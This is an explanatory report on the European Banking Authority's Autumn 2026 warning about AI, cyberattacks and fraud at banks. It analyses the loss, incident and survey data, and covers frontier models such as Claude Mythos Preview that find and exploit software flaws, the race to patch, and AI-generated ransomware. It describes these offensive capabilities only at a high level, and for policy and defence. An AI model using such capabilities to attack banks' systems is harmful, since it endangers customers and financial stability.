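# The European Banking Authority's November 2026 warning on AI, cyberattacks and fraud at banks

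## The European Banking Authority and how it assesses risks to banks

On 19 November 2026 the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common rules for banks, published its Autumn 2026 Risk Assessment Report. In it, the EBA warned that the use of artificial intelligence raises the risk of cyberattacks and fraud against banks. The EBA added that banks' dependence on the main computing suppliers could allow a disruption to spread to many institutions, according to *Organismo europeo alerta sobre riesgos de la inteligencia artificial para los bancos*, an AFP story in La Nación.

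The warning is part of a report that is fairly positive about banks overall. The EBA's accompanying press release, *EU/EEA banks continue to display resilience amid sovereign debt pressures, borrower vulnerabilities* (2026), describes banks in the EU and the European Economic Area (EEA, which adds Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) as resilient, with strong capital, liquidity and profits. It lists four matters that call for vigilance, the last of which is "evolving operational threats".

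### What the EBA does, and who supervises the banks

The EU set up the EBA in 2011 and based it in Paris, according to the European Union's *European Banking Authority (EBA)*. Its main work is the Single Rulebook, one set of rules on capital, liquidity and risk management for banks throughout the EU. The EBA writes the detailed parts as guidelines and binding technical standards. It also pushes national supervisors to apply the rules consistently, runs EU-wide stress tests and publishes regular reports on risk.

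The EBA also has some powers over supervisors. Its *Missions and tasks* lists investigating national authorities that may have misapplied EU law and addressing decisions to individual authorities. The EBA also mediates when authorities in different countries disagree about a cross-border case.

The EBA does not supervise individual banks, so it does not send inspectors into Deutsche Bank or decide how much extra capital Crédit Agricole must hold. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national authorities do this, and they have worked as one system since November 2014. According to the legal scholar Ferran, the ECB directly supervises the "significant" banks through teams of its own and national staff, while national authorities supervise the smaller banks from day to day under ECB oversight. In EU countries outside this system, such as Sweden and Poland, the national authority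 supervises alone. The ECB also sets its own agenda, and it published its *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026) on the same day as the EBA's report.

The November warning does not require banks to do anything. The EBA's legal basis for issuing it is Article 32 of the agency's founding regulation. *Risk reports and other thematic work*, published by the EBA, explains that this article requires the agency to assess market developments and report its findings to the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission, the European Systemic Risk Board and the public. A bank would change its defences because of the report only if a supervisor asked it to or it decided to do so itself.

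The EBA has a more direct role in overseeing the companies that supply banks with technology. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU law on risks from information and communication technology (ICT) in finance, has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to manage those risks and report serious incidents, and it puts the suppliers most important to the sector, called critical providers, under direct EU oversight.

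The EBA shares that oversight with EIOPA, which covers insurance and pensions, and ESMA, which covers securities markets. Together the three are the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), and they also issue joint assessments such as the EBA's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit* (2026). The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors the financial system as a whole. Its chair, ECB president Christine Lagarde, has said that AI tests regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across many institutions, as The Brussels Times reported in *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026).

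### Operational risk and the terms of an attack

Cyberattacks and fraud both fall under operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems or from outside events. Examples include losses from a clerk paying the wrong account, a payment system crashing, or a thief breaking into the network. Credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay, is a separate and much larger category. Banks must hold capital against both. Operational risk accounted for 13.4% of banks' total capital requirements at the end of 2025, up from 10.6% a year earlier, according to the *Risk Assessment Report of the European Banking Authority* (2026), the June edition of the same series. Part of that increase came from new rules on how to calculate the requirement, so it is a poor measure of how much the risk itself grew.

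A *technology provider* is an outside company that supplies a bank with ICT services, such as cloud computing, software or an AI model. If a bank keeps its customer accounts on servers rented from a cloud company and those servers fail, customers cannot pay, even though nothing inside the bank has broken. Any other bank that uses the same servers has the same problem at the same time.

A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that an attacker can use, such as a fault in a mobile banking app that lets one customer open another customer's account. The software's maker fixes it with an update called a *patch*, but a bank stays exposed until it has installed the patch on every machine that runs the software. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. The zero-days that worried the EBA in June were in major operating systems. If the operating system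 on a bank's payment servers had a zero-day, staff would have only indirect defences, such as disconnecting the servers from the internet.

*Social engineering* means deceiving a person into giving access, information or money. For example, a caller might pose as the bank's fraud department and get a customer to read out a login code, or someone might send a bank employee a convincing request to reset a password. Neither attack relies on a software flaw, so patching does not prevent them.

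A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The frontier models in the June report are mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can read and write program code. A bank can use such a model to find and patch vulnerabilities in its own payment software, but a criminal can use a similar model to look for vulnerabilities in the same software. The EBA acknowledged both uses and worried that defenders may not be able to fix vulnerabilities as fast as the models find them.

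### How the EBA makes a Risk Assessment Report

The report appears twice a year, the EBA's chairperson, François-Louis Michaud, told the Council of the EU in *Banking Prudential* (2026). Since June 2026 the EBA has published it with its quarterly table of risk indicators and the results of the Risk Assessment Questionnaire, a survey of banks. The agency's economists write the report, and its Board of Supervisors, which includes the national authorities, comments on it.

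For the June 2026 edition, the EBA used the returns of 161 banks from 30 EEA countries, which together hold more than 80% of the sector's assets. The 161 include some subsidiaries as well as their parents, such as BNP Paribas Fortis in Belgium and BNP Paribas in France. Counting only the top company of each group within the EEA leaves 129. A smaller group of 85 banks answered the questionnaire. The EBA also used the incident reports that firms file under DORA, market intelligence and informal conversations. These sources measure different things, which are easy to confuse.

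Banks report losses to their supervisors in **supervisory returns**, which follow a common format, and the supervisors pass the data to the EBA every quarter. For 2025, the returns showed about 3.9 million operational loss events, 25% more than in 2024, while total losses fell by 5% to €15.2 billion. New ICT events fell from about 46,000 in 2024 to 26,000 in 2025, but the ICT losses included in the total rose from roughly €0.65 billion to €0.73 billion. That is an average of about €14,000 per event in 2024 and €28,000 in 2025, though the true averages will differ a little because the loss figures include adjustments to earlier years' cases.

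This is the most concrete evidence in the report because it counts money already lost, but it covers only part of the problem. An attack that a bank repels may cost it nothing and so not be recorded as a loss. If a customer falls for a scam and the bank does not refund the money, the customer bears the loss, so it is not in the bank's figures. It is also impossible to tell from a sum in euros whether the thief used AI. The returns also arrive late, so most of the supervisory data in the June 2026 edition describe the position on 31 December 2025.

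**Incident reports** are quicker and cover disruptions as well as losses. Under DORA, a financial firm must report any major ICT-related incident, meaning one with a high adverse impact on the systems that support its critical or important functions. For example, a bank would probably have to report a day-long outage of its payment service.

Between January 2025 and March 2026 the EBA received over 18,000 such reports. Firms file an initial report, one or more intermediate reports and a final report for each incident, so the number of incidents was much smaller. At exactly three reports per incident, 18,000 reports would cover 6,000 incidents. Firms later reclassified 5% of the incidents as not major. The largest category was system failure, which can result from a faulty update as well as from an attack. Among the cybersecurity incidents at banks, the most common techniques were identity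 theft, the copying or altering of data, and denial-of-service attacks, in which the attacker floods a website with traffic until it stops responding. None of the categories that the June report names separates attacks made with AI from attacks made without it. The EBA had little more than a year of filings, so it could not yet show a long trend.

**The questionnaire** records what banks think. The EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026), spring edition, asked each bank to choose up to three main drivers of operational risk from eleven options. These included cyber risk and data security (a single option), fraud, IT failures, outsourcing, conduct and legal risk, organisational change, money laundering, climate and "other". Of the banks surveyed, 74% chose cyber risk and data security, 52% fraud, 45% conduct and legal risk, and 31% IT failures.

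Those percentages are the shares of banks that put an item in their top three risks. They do not measure how large or likely a risk is, and a bank that is very worried about cyberattacks counts the same as one that chose them only to complete its list. Because the number of choices is capped, a bank that becomes more worried about sanctions may have to drop another risk from its list, even though that risk has not shrunk. The share naming cyber risk had been 82% a year earlier. The EBA suggested that the fall, together with lower figures for fraud and IT failures, might reflect better management of technology risk. The lower figures might also mean that some banks found a more pressing third choice.

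The survey has 85 respondents and weights them equally, so each bank accounts for about 1.2 percentage points, and Banco Santander counts as much as Bank of Valletta. Small changes therefore deserve little attention. For instance, the share of banks reporting eleven or more serious cyberattacks in half a year rose from 7% to 11% between the last two rounds in the June report, a difference of about three banks.

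The attack figures have other weaknesses. Banks answer in ranges (none, 1 to 10, 11 to 20, 21 to 50, more than 50), so the answers cannot be added up to a total. The question covers attacks that caused a major incident and those that "could have potentially resulted" in one, and each bank has to judge for itself what could have happened. The dates are also inconsistent. The spring form asked about the second half of 2025, but the June report presents the answers as figures for the first half of 2026, which had not ended when the banks replied in February and March. The EBA seems to have labelled the answers by when it collected them. Comparing them with the loss data or the incident reports therefore requires moving them back six months.

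One question in the spring round dealt directly with AI. The EBA asked banks in which types of ICT incident AI amplifies their vulnerabilities, and listed five: malicious actions such as deepfake impersonation and automated phishing, breaches of confidentiality, tampering with data, attacks that take systems down, and malfunctions of the bank's own AI. The only other option was "Information not available", so a bank that had looked for amplification and found none could not say so. The answers can therefore show where banks expect AI to hurt them most, but they are weak evidence on whether it does, because the question was worded on the assumption that it does.

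The questionnaire is more useful for comparisons over time. The autumn 2025 edition, the EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2025), also had 85 respondents, who could choose up to three of the same eleven drivers. When a figure changes a lot between two such rounds, or keeps moving in one direction over several, the most likely reason is that banks' opinions have changed.

The EBA's remaining sources are market intelligence and conversation. These can reveal a new danger before it causes losses or reportable incidents, but readers cannot check them. Frontier models are the obvious example. In its June passage on them, the EBA relied on an April 2026 warning from CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, that the most advanced models could exploit vulnerabilities faster than they are usually patched. By then, banks had already submitted their questionnaires, and the loss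 data ran only to the end of 2025.

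## What the EBA's Autumn 2026 report said and the data behind it

The EBA's main conclusion in November was that European banks are in good condition. In its press release, *EU/EEA banks continue to display resilience amid sovereign debt pressures* (2026), it noted that banks were still increasing their financing of the economy. Besides operational threats, it was concerned about geopolitical uncertainty, a sudden repricing of government debt, and the growing links between financial firms. Most of the EBA's risk assessment series deals with loans, funding and capital. In the previous edition, the June *Risk Assessment Report* (2026), operational risk takes up six of about seventy pages.

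The EBA could warn about cyberattacks and still find banks resilient because the recorded losses are small for the sector as a whole. European banks held about €31 trillion of assets at the end of 2025. They lost €15.2 billion to operational failures and other operational risks that year, or about 5 cents for every €100 of assets. ICT losses made up about a quarter of a cent of that. Banks also held capital worth nearly 5% of their risk-weighted assets (assets scaled by how risky they are) beyond what supervisors required or recommended. Losses would have to be many times larger to threaten the sector's solvency.

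However, capital cannot restart a payment system or recover stolen customer data, so a bank with excellent capital ratios can still be unable to make payments for two days. In June the EBA said the things to protect were customers' trust and banks' ability to keep operating.

### The passages on technology

According to AFP's story in La Nación, the EBA wrote that digitalisation creates opportunities while changing banks' operational risks, and that geopolitical tensions can amplify threats to banks and critical financial infrastructure. The EBA gave more detail in the June edition, where it mentioned state-sponsored attacks, possible sabotage of financial infrastructure, and "hacktivists", who disrupt banks for political reasons. None of these attackers needs AI, so some of the rise in cyber risk that the EBA describes would exist without it.

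The EBA also described benefits of AI. Banks expect it to make their staff more productive and improve customer service, as La Nación reported, and they already use it to find weaknesses in their systems and strengthen controls.

Banks' plans for higher profits in 2027 and 2028 relied on lower staff and administrative costs, which the EBA said in June might be "a rather optimistic assumption". Administrative costs include ICT, where spending may have to keep rising. A bank that replaces part of a call centre with a chatbot saves on wages but has to pay for the chatbot and its security.

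AFP's story also mentions the theft from the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, which happened almost three weeks before the report came out. The thieves took more than €100 million, according to Aristegui Noticias' version of the story, *La IA aumenta el riesgo de ciberataques y fraudes bancarios* (2026). AFP presented the theft as recent news and did not attribute to the EBA any view on how the thieves got in or whether they used AI, so the story is not evidence that the EBA based its warning on the case.

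### Three claims in one headline

Coverage of the report tends to run together three different claims:

- Criminals use AI to attack banks and defraud their customers.
- The AI that banks themselves use adds new weaknesses.
- Many banks depend on the same technology providers, so one failure can disrupt all of them.

Criminals can use AI to clone a voice and persuade a customer to transfer money. A weakness in a bank's own AI can lead its chatbot to reveal one customer's balance to another, possibly without any criminal involvement. A cloud company's failed software update can stop payments at twenty banks without an attacker or an AI model. Better fraud filters would help only with the cloned voice.

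La Nación merged two of these claims in its summary of the AFP story, writing that AI and technological dependence together raise the risk of cyberattacks and bank fraud. In the story itself, the EBA links dependence to the spread of disruptions, not to fraud.

The EBA's firmest claim was about **criminals' use of AI**. In its opening sentence, AFP reported without qualification that the use of AI raises the risk of cyberattacks and fraud against banks. This is AFP's paraphrase, and it doesn't specify who is using the AI, although criminals are the obvious reading. In June the EBA was almost as direct, writing that the newest language models were "at the very least, further increasing cyber risk". It was more tentative about the details, writing, for example, that the models "may" enable highly sophisticated attacks and that smaller banks were "possibly" more vulnerable than large ones because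 they have fewer people to respond.

In the same edition, the EBA stated as fact that AI increasingly amplifies social engineering. The survey answers it cited there show that stolen customer credentials are common in successful attacks. Those answers are better evidence of how attackers get in than of how much AI helps them, because nobody can tell from a stolen password whether a person or a language model wrote the email used to obtain it.

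**Weaknesses in banks' own AI** do not appear in AFP's account of the November report, which mentions banks' AI only as a benefit. The EBA did warn about them in June, when it listed possible harms including operational failures, bias, poor data, legal trouble, and trading algorithms that all react to a market fall in the same way. It wrote that such failures "could also have systemic implications" and reminded banks that DORA's rules on testing, incident reporting and suppliers also apply to their AI systems. It did not say how many incidents banks' AI had caused or estimate the losses.

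On **shared providers**, AFP quotes the EBA as writing only that disruptions "could" spread. The three ESAs listed external dependencies and emerging technologies as separate vulnerabilities in their autumn 2026 risk update, which the EBA also published. The ECB was more definite than the EBA, writing in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, that rising cyber threats and heavy reliance on "a small cluster of third-party providers" amplify operational risk. It also covered AI adoption and the link between AI and cyber risk in separate special features, keeping apart two of the claims that headlines merge.

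The EBA's survey only partly supports the claim about providers. In the spring round, about 80% of banks saw their dependence on ICT providers from outside the EEA as a risk or challenge, and about 60% said the same of payment services. According to the EBA, most of those worried about ICT providers had at least partly dealt with the problem. But the question covered where providers are based, not whether banks share them. If 85 banks each rented servers from a different American company, all 85 could report a dependence on foreign providers, yet the failure of one company would affect only one bank. To estimate how far a disruption would spread, the EBA needs to know which banks use which provider for which service.

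### Stronger language and calmer banks

The EBA's emphasis moved towards technology over three editions of its report. It published the Autumn 2025 edition on 4 December 2025. The full title of the press release, *Strong capital and profitability in EU/EEA banks* (2025), includes the general phrase "operational threats", and the executive summary of the *Risk Assessment Report* (2025) opens with geopolitical instability and pressure on public finances. In June 2026 the press release included technology in its title, *EU/EEA banks remain resilient amid rising geopolitical, market and technological risks*, and the report had a passage on frontier models. The full title of the November release ends with "rising cyber threats".

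The change in title is interesting because banks' own answers had been moving the other way. It is weak evidence, though, since an agency may choose a title with the news in mind. In spring 2026, 74% of banks named cyber risk as a main driver of operational risk, down from 82% a year earlier. The share naming fraud also fell, although the EBA wrote that fraud risk had "grown sharply in the last 3 years".

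Timing is probably part of the explanation, since banks answered the spring survey before CERT-EU warned about frontier models. Cyber risk also remained the most common answer, 22 percentage points ahead of fraud, so banks were still concerned about cyberattacks.

### What the losses and capital requirements add

The average loss per new ICT event doubled in 2025, from about €14,000 to €28,000. The EBA took this as a sign that ICT failures do more damage when they happen, but that reading is less convincing because most of the increase came from a fall in the number of events. Total losses rose by about 12%, while the number of events fell by 43%, to 26,000. If total losses had stayed at their 2024 level of €0.65 billion, the average would still have reached €25,000, so the fall in events accounts for roughly €11,000 of the €14,000 increase.

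The interpretation depends on which events disappeared. Suppose banks had stopped recording 20,000 minor glitches that cost €100 each. Total losses would have fallen by only €2 million, and the average would have risen to almost €25,000 without any incident becoming more harmful. Banks may also have prevented many small failures while the large ones got worse. The totals are consistent with both explanations. It is more certain that banks lost about €80 million more to ICT events than in the year before.

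ICT losses made up about 5% of all operational losses in 2025, up from about 4% in 2024. ICT events are rare but expensive compared with the average operational loss event, which cost about €3,900. A single theft of €100 million, the size of the one at Arkéa, would have raised ICT losses for 2025 by 14% if the bank had recorded it under ICT. The loss data arrive late, so the Arkéa loss would probably first appear in the mid-2027 edition.

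Capital requirements are a worse guide to cyber risk. Operational risk's share of them rose during 2025, which the EBA attributed "to some extent" to new calculation rules. Banks had previously used several methods, and some large banks relied on their own statistical models. In January 2025, the revised EU capital regulation, known as CRR3, replaced these with a single formula based on a bank's income from interest, fees and other business. EU lawmakers chose to leave a bank's past losses out of the formula. A bank with an income measure of €1 billion must hold €120 million against operational risk, regardless of how much it lost to cyberattacks the year before.

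Under this formula the requirement rises when a bank earns more, not directly because of a wave of attacks, and better defences do not lower it. The EBA found increases in a large majority of countries, with little difference between them, which also fits a change of rules that moves every bank to the same formula. The EBA mentioned the increase while arguing that risks to operational resilience had become more systemic, but the increase does little to support that argument.

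### Whether attacks had increased

In June the EBA also wrote that "data confirm that cyberattacks have not materially increased". Of all the sentences in the series, this is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the November warning describes a surge already under way.

The main evidence for it is the survey question on serious attacks, those that caused or could have caused a major ICT-related incident. Over three rounds, the share of banks reporting no such attack in half a year rose from 42% to 49% to 56%. The share reporting no attack that caused a major incident rose from 71% to 78% between the last two rounds.

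At the same time, more banks reported a large number of attacks. Each of the last two rounds had 85 respondents, so the percentages convert into approximate numbers of banks:

| Serious attacks in half a year | Autumn 2025 round | Spring 2026 round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 banks (49%) | 48 banks (56%) |
| 1 to 10 | 37 banks (44%) | 28 banks (33%) |
| 11 or more | 6 banks (7%) | 9 banks (11%) |

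The group with 1 to 10 attacks shrank by nine banks, and the group with 11 or more grew by three. The total number of attacks could have risen or fallen, depending on the average number per bank in each group. If the averages were 5 and 15, the total would be 275 in both rounds. With 5 and 20, it would rise from 305 to 320, and with 5 and 11, it would fall from 251 to 239. If the averages stay the same between rounds, the total rises when the higher group's average is more than three times the lower group's. That is quite possible, because the higher group has no upper limit.

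The survey therefore supports the statement that fewer banks suffered serious attacks, but it does not establish that there were fewer attacks, because attackers may have concentrated on a small number of banks. The EBA's phrase "not materially increased" fairly summarizes the share of banks affected, but "confirm" is too strong for the number of attacks.

The EBA also took the answers as a sign that banks' defences had improved. Of the roughly 43 banks with a serious attack in the autumn 2025 round, about 25 had at least one that caused a major incident. In the spring, about 19 out of 37 did, so the proportion fell from nearly three in five to about half. Better defences could explain the fall, but so could weaker attacks, or banks becoming quicker to classify a repelled attack as one that could have been serious.

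The EBA noted that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that denial-of-service attacks made up a large majority of reported incidents in the financial sector in 2025. Politically motivated groups often carry out these attacks, which can keep customers out of online banking for an afternoon but don't depend on finding an unknown flaw in the bank's software. Because they make up most of the count, the number of reported incidents could stay flat even if a rarer and more damaging kind of attack became easier.

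### What changed by November

The June statement about attacks rests on survey answers about the second half of 2025, so its evidence that attacks had not increased ends four months before CERT-EU's warning about frontier models. The survey cannot show whether those models have since led to more attacks. But it does count against the idea that AI had already caused a general increase by the end of 2025, by which time criminals had had access to capable language models for some years.

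The EBA published a new survey round with the November report. If the survey again covered the previous half-year, the answers are for January to June 2026, which includes the first months after CERT-EU's warning but not the theft from Arkéa. Neither AFP's story nor the EBA's short summary of the press release contains figures from the survey. The phrase "rising cyber threats" in the title could be accurate even if the number of attacks was flat, because a threat grows when attackers become more capable, even before they succeed more often.

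The 56% from the spring round is the figure to compare with the new answers. A fall of one or two points would mean very little, but a fall below 42% would erase the previous year's improvement and be much harder to explain by chance. The share of banks with 11 or more attacks matters as much because, judging by the spring figures, the problem may be growing at a few banks while shrinking at most.

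On 20 November, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported that the ECB's latest annual supervisory review had found cyber and ICT deficiencies at 92% of the banks it supervises. Nearly three-quarters received poor scores.

These results are hard to reconcile with a simple story of improving defences, but they do not refute it, because a bank can improve every year and still have deficiencies. A deficiency is a fault the bank has to correct and does not mean that attackers have broken in. Supervisors may also have become better at finding deficiencies. In June the EBA cited a February 2026 review which concluded that national authorities had made some progress in assessing ICT risk, and more thorough inspections tend to reveal more problems.

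The ECB's finding supports the November warning because it concerns how exposed banks are to future attacks, which the attack counts don't measure. A bank has months to fix a weakness that a skilled attacker would need months to find. If AI cuts that search to days, the weakness becomes more dangerous even though nothing at the bank has changed. How much danger this adds depends on how well the models find and exploit flaws in real software and how quickly banks can install the patches.

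## AI models that find software flaws

On 7 April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose language model that is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in important software before criminals had a similar tool.

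In April, CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* reported that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities on its own, some of them in decades-old code. The EBA cited this analysis in June. Twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations received access to the model. In a test on the part of Firefox that runs programs in web pages, it produced a working attack 181 times in several hundred attempts. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice.

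The ESRB wrote in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that developers had trained these models mainly to write good code, and that the models became skilled at finding flaws as a result. Other companies are therefore likely to reach the same level just by making their models better at coding.

### Why bank supervisors became concerned

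The first problem for European supervisors was that their banks couldn't use Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The model's announcement led to briefings for the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England, but no EU institution had access, according to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos*. By mid-May several large US banks were using the model and fixing weaknesses in their own systems, according to a Reuters report repeated in Statement's *AI Is Reshaping Cyber Threats, ECB Warns Banks to Act* (2026). Frank Elderson of the ECB said in May that the lack of access made it more important for euro area banks to act quickly.

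Anthropic later extended access to some EU institutions, though not in every member state. It then withdrew access, citing US export controls, the ESRB wrote in July. The withdrawal was short, with Anthropic's most advanced models returning on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026). But it showed European supervisors that a decision in Washington could deprive banks of a defensive tool. *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (ESRB, 2026) reports that the ESRB's board had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" in June.

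### The race to patch

A researcher who finds a vulnerability usually tells the software's maker privately. The maker often has up to 90 days to write a patch before the researcher publishes the flaw. Once the patch is out, every bank that runs the software has to test and install it. Attackers can start work at the same time, because the patch shows which part of the program was faulty. Skilled people used to need a long time to turn that knowledge into a working attack. According to the ESRB, frontier models can reportedly do it in much less than a day.

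Suppose a bank installs every important patch 14 days after its release. If attackers need 30 days to build a working attack, the bank is protected 16 days before the attack is ready. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the bank is exposed for 12 days per flaw, even though it patches as fast as before. The exposure is the bank's patching time minus the attackers' building time, or zero if the attackers are slower.

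The table adds a faster and a slower bank to the illustration. The slower bank takes 45 days, the midpoint of the 30 to 60 days that CERT-EU gives as typical for large organisations.

| When a working attack exists | Exposure if the bank patches in 3 days | In 14 days | In 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days after the patch | 0 days | 0 days | 15 days |
| 2 days after the patch | 1 day | 12 days | 43 days |
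| 7 days before the patch | 10 days | 21 days | 52 days |

When attackers needed 30 days, the bank gained nothing by cutting its patching time from 14 days to 3. Now that they need 2 days, the same change cuts its exposure from 12 days to 1. If the attack comes a week before the patch is available, even a bank that patches instantly is exposed for that week and has to rely on other defences.

An attack is possible on these days, but most of them may pass without one because an attacker still has to choose this bank and get past its other controls. The number of flaws also matters, since twenty flaws a year at 12 days each add up to 240 days, although some would overlap.

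The last row of the table is based on a real estimate from Google's *M-Trends 2026* report, which CERT-EU cites. The report put the mean time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and its exploitation at minus seven days, compared with 63 days in 2018. An average can't establish CERT-EU's conclusion that exploitation "typically" happens before a patch exists. If attackers exploited four flaws 10 days after the patch and a fifth 75 days before it, the mean would also be minus seven days, but a bank that patched within 10 days would have fixed four of the five in time.

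The fall since 2018 also happened before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so that model can't have caused it. When frontier models arrived, the time banks had to act before attackers was already shrinking.

A bank that fixed every software flaw before attackers could exploit it would still be vulnerable to other kinds of intrusion. Software exploits were the most common starting point for the intrusions that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, accounting for 32% of them, according to CERT-EU. About two-thirds began some other way, such as with a stolen password.

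### Why banks patch slowly

A bank has to test a patch before installing it on its payment system, because the system has to keep running and the new version may not work with the dozens of other programs that exchange data with it. Staff try the patch on a copy of the system first and prepare a way to return to the old version. Financial regulation also requires formal testing and risk assessment before a change, and the ESRB acknowledges that these requirements can slow down defensive measures.

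The caution is reasonable, because a bank that skips testing to close a 12-day gap might cause the kind of outage it wanted to prevent. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world without any attack. The ESRB cites estimates that the crash cost the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, more than $5 billion. That is several times what European banks lost to new ICT events in all of 2025.

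Old systems are even harder to secure. Many banks run software that was not designed with today's attackers in mind, and its maker may no longer issue patches. If a supplier owns the software, the bank has to wait for the supplier to fix it. Much commercial software also contains open-source components, which small groups of volunteers may maintain. Some of those groups already receive more reports of flaws than they can handle. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed the programme under which they paid people to report flaws. CERT-EU wrote that in April HackerOne, which runs such programmes, stopped taking new submissions to one for open-source software because AI-generated reports had overwhelmed the people who check reports and fix flaws.

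Banks with a backlog of flaws usually patch the most dangerous ones first, which works while few are critical. Staff assess each flaw separately, so a sudden increase in critical flaws leaves minor ones unpatched for longer, and frontier models can combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. The ESRB expects this to overload banks' current procedures. The ECB now considers monthly patching inadequate, according to The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*.

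### Large and small banks

In June the EBA feared that frontier models "may also amplify a divide between large and smaller banks".

The likely reason is that many defensive costs are fixed. The ESRB lists staff, dealings with regulators and licences for security tools. If tools and specialists cost €2 million a year, that is 0.1% of annual costs for a bank that spends €2 billion, but 4% for one that spends €50 million. The smaller bank may still struggle to find anyone to hire.

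Small banks may not always do worse. Large banks tend to have more systems to patch, often including old ones inherited through mergers. Many small banks rent standard software from a supplier that can install one patch for all its customers. Their protection then depends on how quickly the supplier acts, and a delay leaves all of them exposed at once.

The EBA gave no figures on attacks or patching times by bank size. A divide between large and small banks is a reasonable prediction, but the EBA has yet to test it. It could start simply by breaking down its survey results by bank size.

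The EBA's advice may be easier for large banks to follow, because most of it requires specialists that small banks lack. The EBA told banks to patch faster, check their systems more often, protect their source code and reduce the number of systems that outsiders can reach. It also recommended testing with AI, but warned that relying too heavily on the models could create new difficulties.

### The ECB's case that AI favours attackers

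*Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), by Wendelborn, Sándor Gardó, Benjamin Klaus and Guido Pistorius, argues more broadly that AI could leave defenders at a disadvantage, at least in the near term. The ECB published it on 16 November, three days before the EBA's autumn report.

Cost is part of the argument that AI could give attackers an advantage. AI agents, models that carry out a series of steps with little human direction, are cheap enough for a criminal to make many attempts. Defenders have to pay for the most advanced models, follow rules on how to use them and make decisions more slowly because they are regulated, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). CERT-EU said in April that an attacker needs only one successful attack and loses little when others fail, while a defender has to check every reported flaw and repair each one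 correctly.

CERT-EU also gave an example of what can happen when attacks become easier. FunkSec, a criminal group with apparently limited technical skill, briefly became the world's most prolific user of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. According to the security company Check Point, AI generated much of FunkSec's software. But having many victims is weak evidence that a group could break into a well-defended bank.

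The ECB authors' second concern is unequal access to models. US models generally lead, but customers can usually use them only through the vendor. Chinese models tend to catch up within months and cost much less, and users can often download and modify them. Chinese models matched Mythos on simpler cybersecurity tests four months after its April release, but only the most advanced models could handle the harder ones.

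If four months is typical, a restricted release gives defenders a short head start. That is enough time for two to four rounds of patching, at the 30 to 60 days per round that CERT-EU describes, if the software's makers find the flaws at the start. A bank outside the programme benefits only from the patches that others produce.

The cheap Chinese models also weaken this part of the ECB's argument. A bank can download them as easily as a criminal can, although its compliance department may not approve their use. Unequal access therefore matters most for difficult attacks, where the best models still have a clear lead. Criminals may not have access to those models either, though state-backed attackers are more likely to.

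The third concern is that even a bank with strong security relies on a small group of outside providers. An attack on one of them could spread through interrupted services, financial links and lost confidence. ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić also said in a speech that day that both the models' cyber abilities and the concentration of providers carry systemic risks, as trend.at's *EZB-Vize warnt vor wachsenden Cyberrisiken durch KI* (2026) reported. Within days ECB president Christine Lagarde had called AI-amplified cyber threats her biggest immediate concern for global finance, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026).

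The authors compared models' prices and their scores on cybersecurity tests, using test data from 11 November. Their attack records came from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, retrieved on 10 November. The price and test data are consistent with the claim that capable models are becoming cheaper and more common.

The attack records are much less useful for judging whether attackers are gaining on banks. The repository covers publicly reported attacks that have a political dimension or affect critical infrastructure, but omits many ransomware attacks made for money. Its managers broadened the inclusion criteria in February 2023, which may explain part of the later rise in recorded attacks. Recent attacks may be missing because reports arrive late. EconoTimes reports that the ECB authors disclosed these limits.

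Even the institutions most worried about attackers' advantage expect it to shrink. The ESRB thinks defensive uses of the models will probably outweigh offensive ones in the longer run. CERT-EU attributes the current surge in discovered flaws to decades in which software makers spent too little on security. Once a maker fixes a flaw, attackers have to find another to break into systems that have installed the patch. None of these institutions says how many years the transition will take, and banks could suffer considerable damage in the meantime.

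### How large the advance was

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that only part of Anthropic's case was clear. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two abilities that an attacker needs, finding a flaw and building an attack that exploits it.

To measure how well models exploit software flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and plotted the models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval is wide, at 3 to 13 months, but even a three-month lead is a significant jump.

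The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. The number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million of free use for the search, and organisations that search much harder will find more flaws even with an older model.

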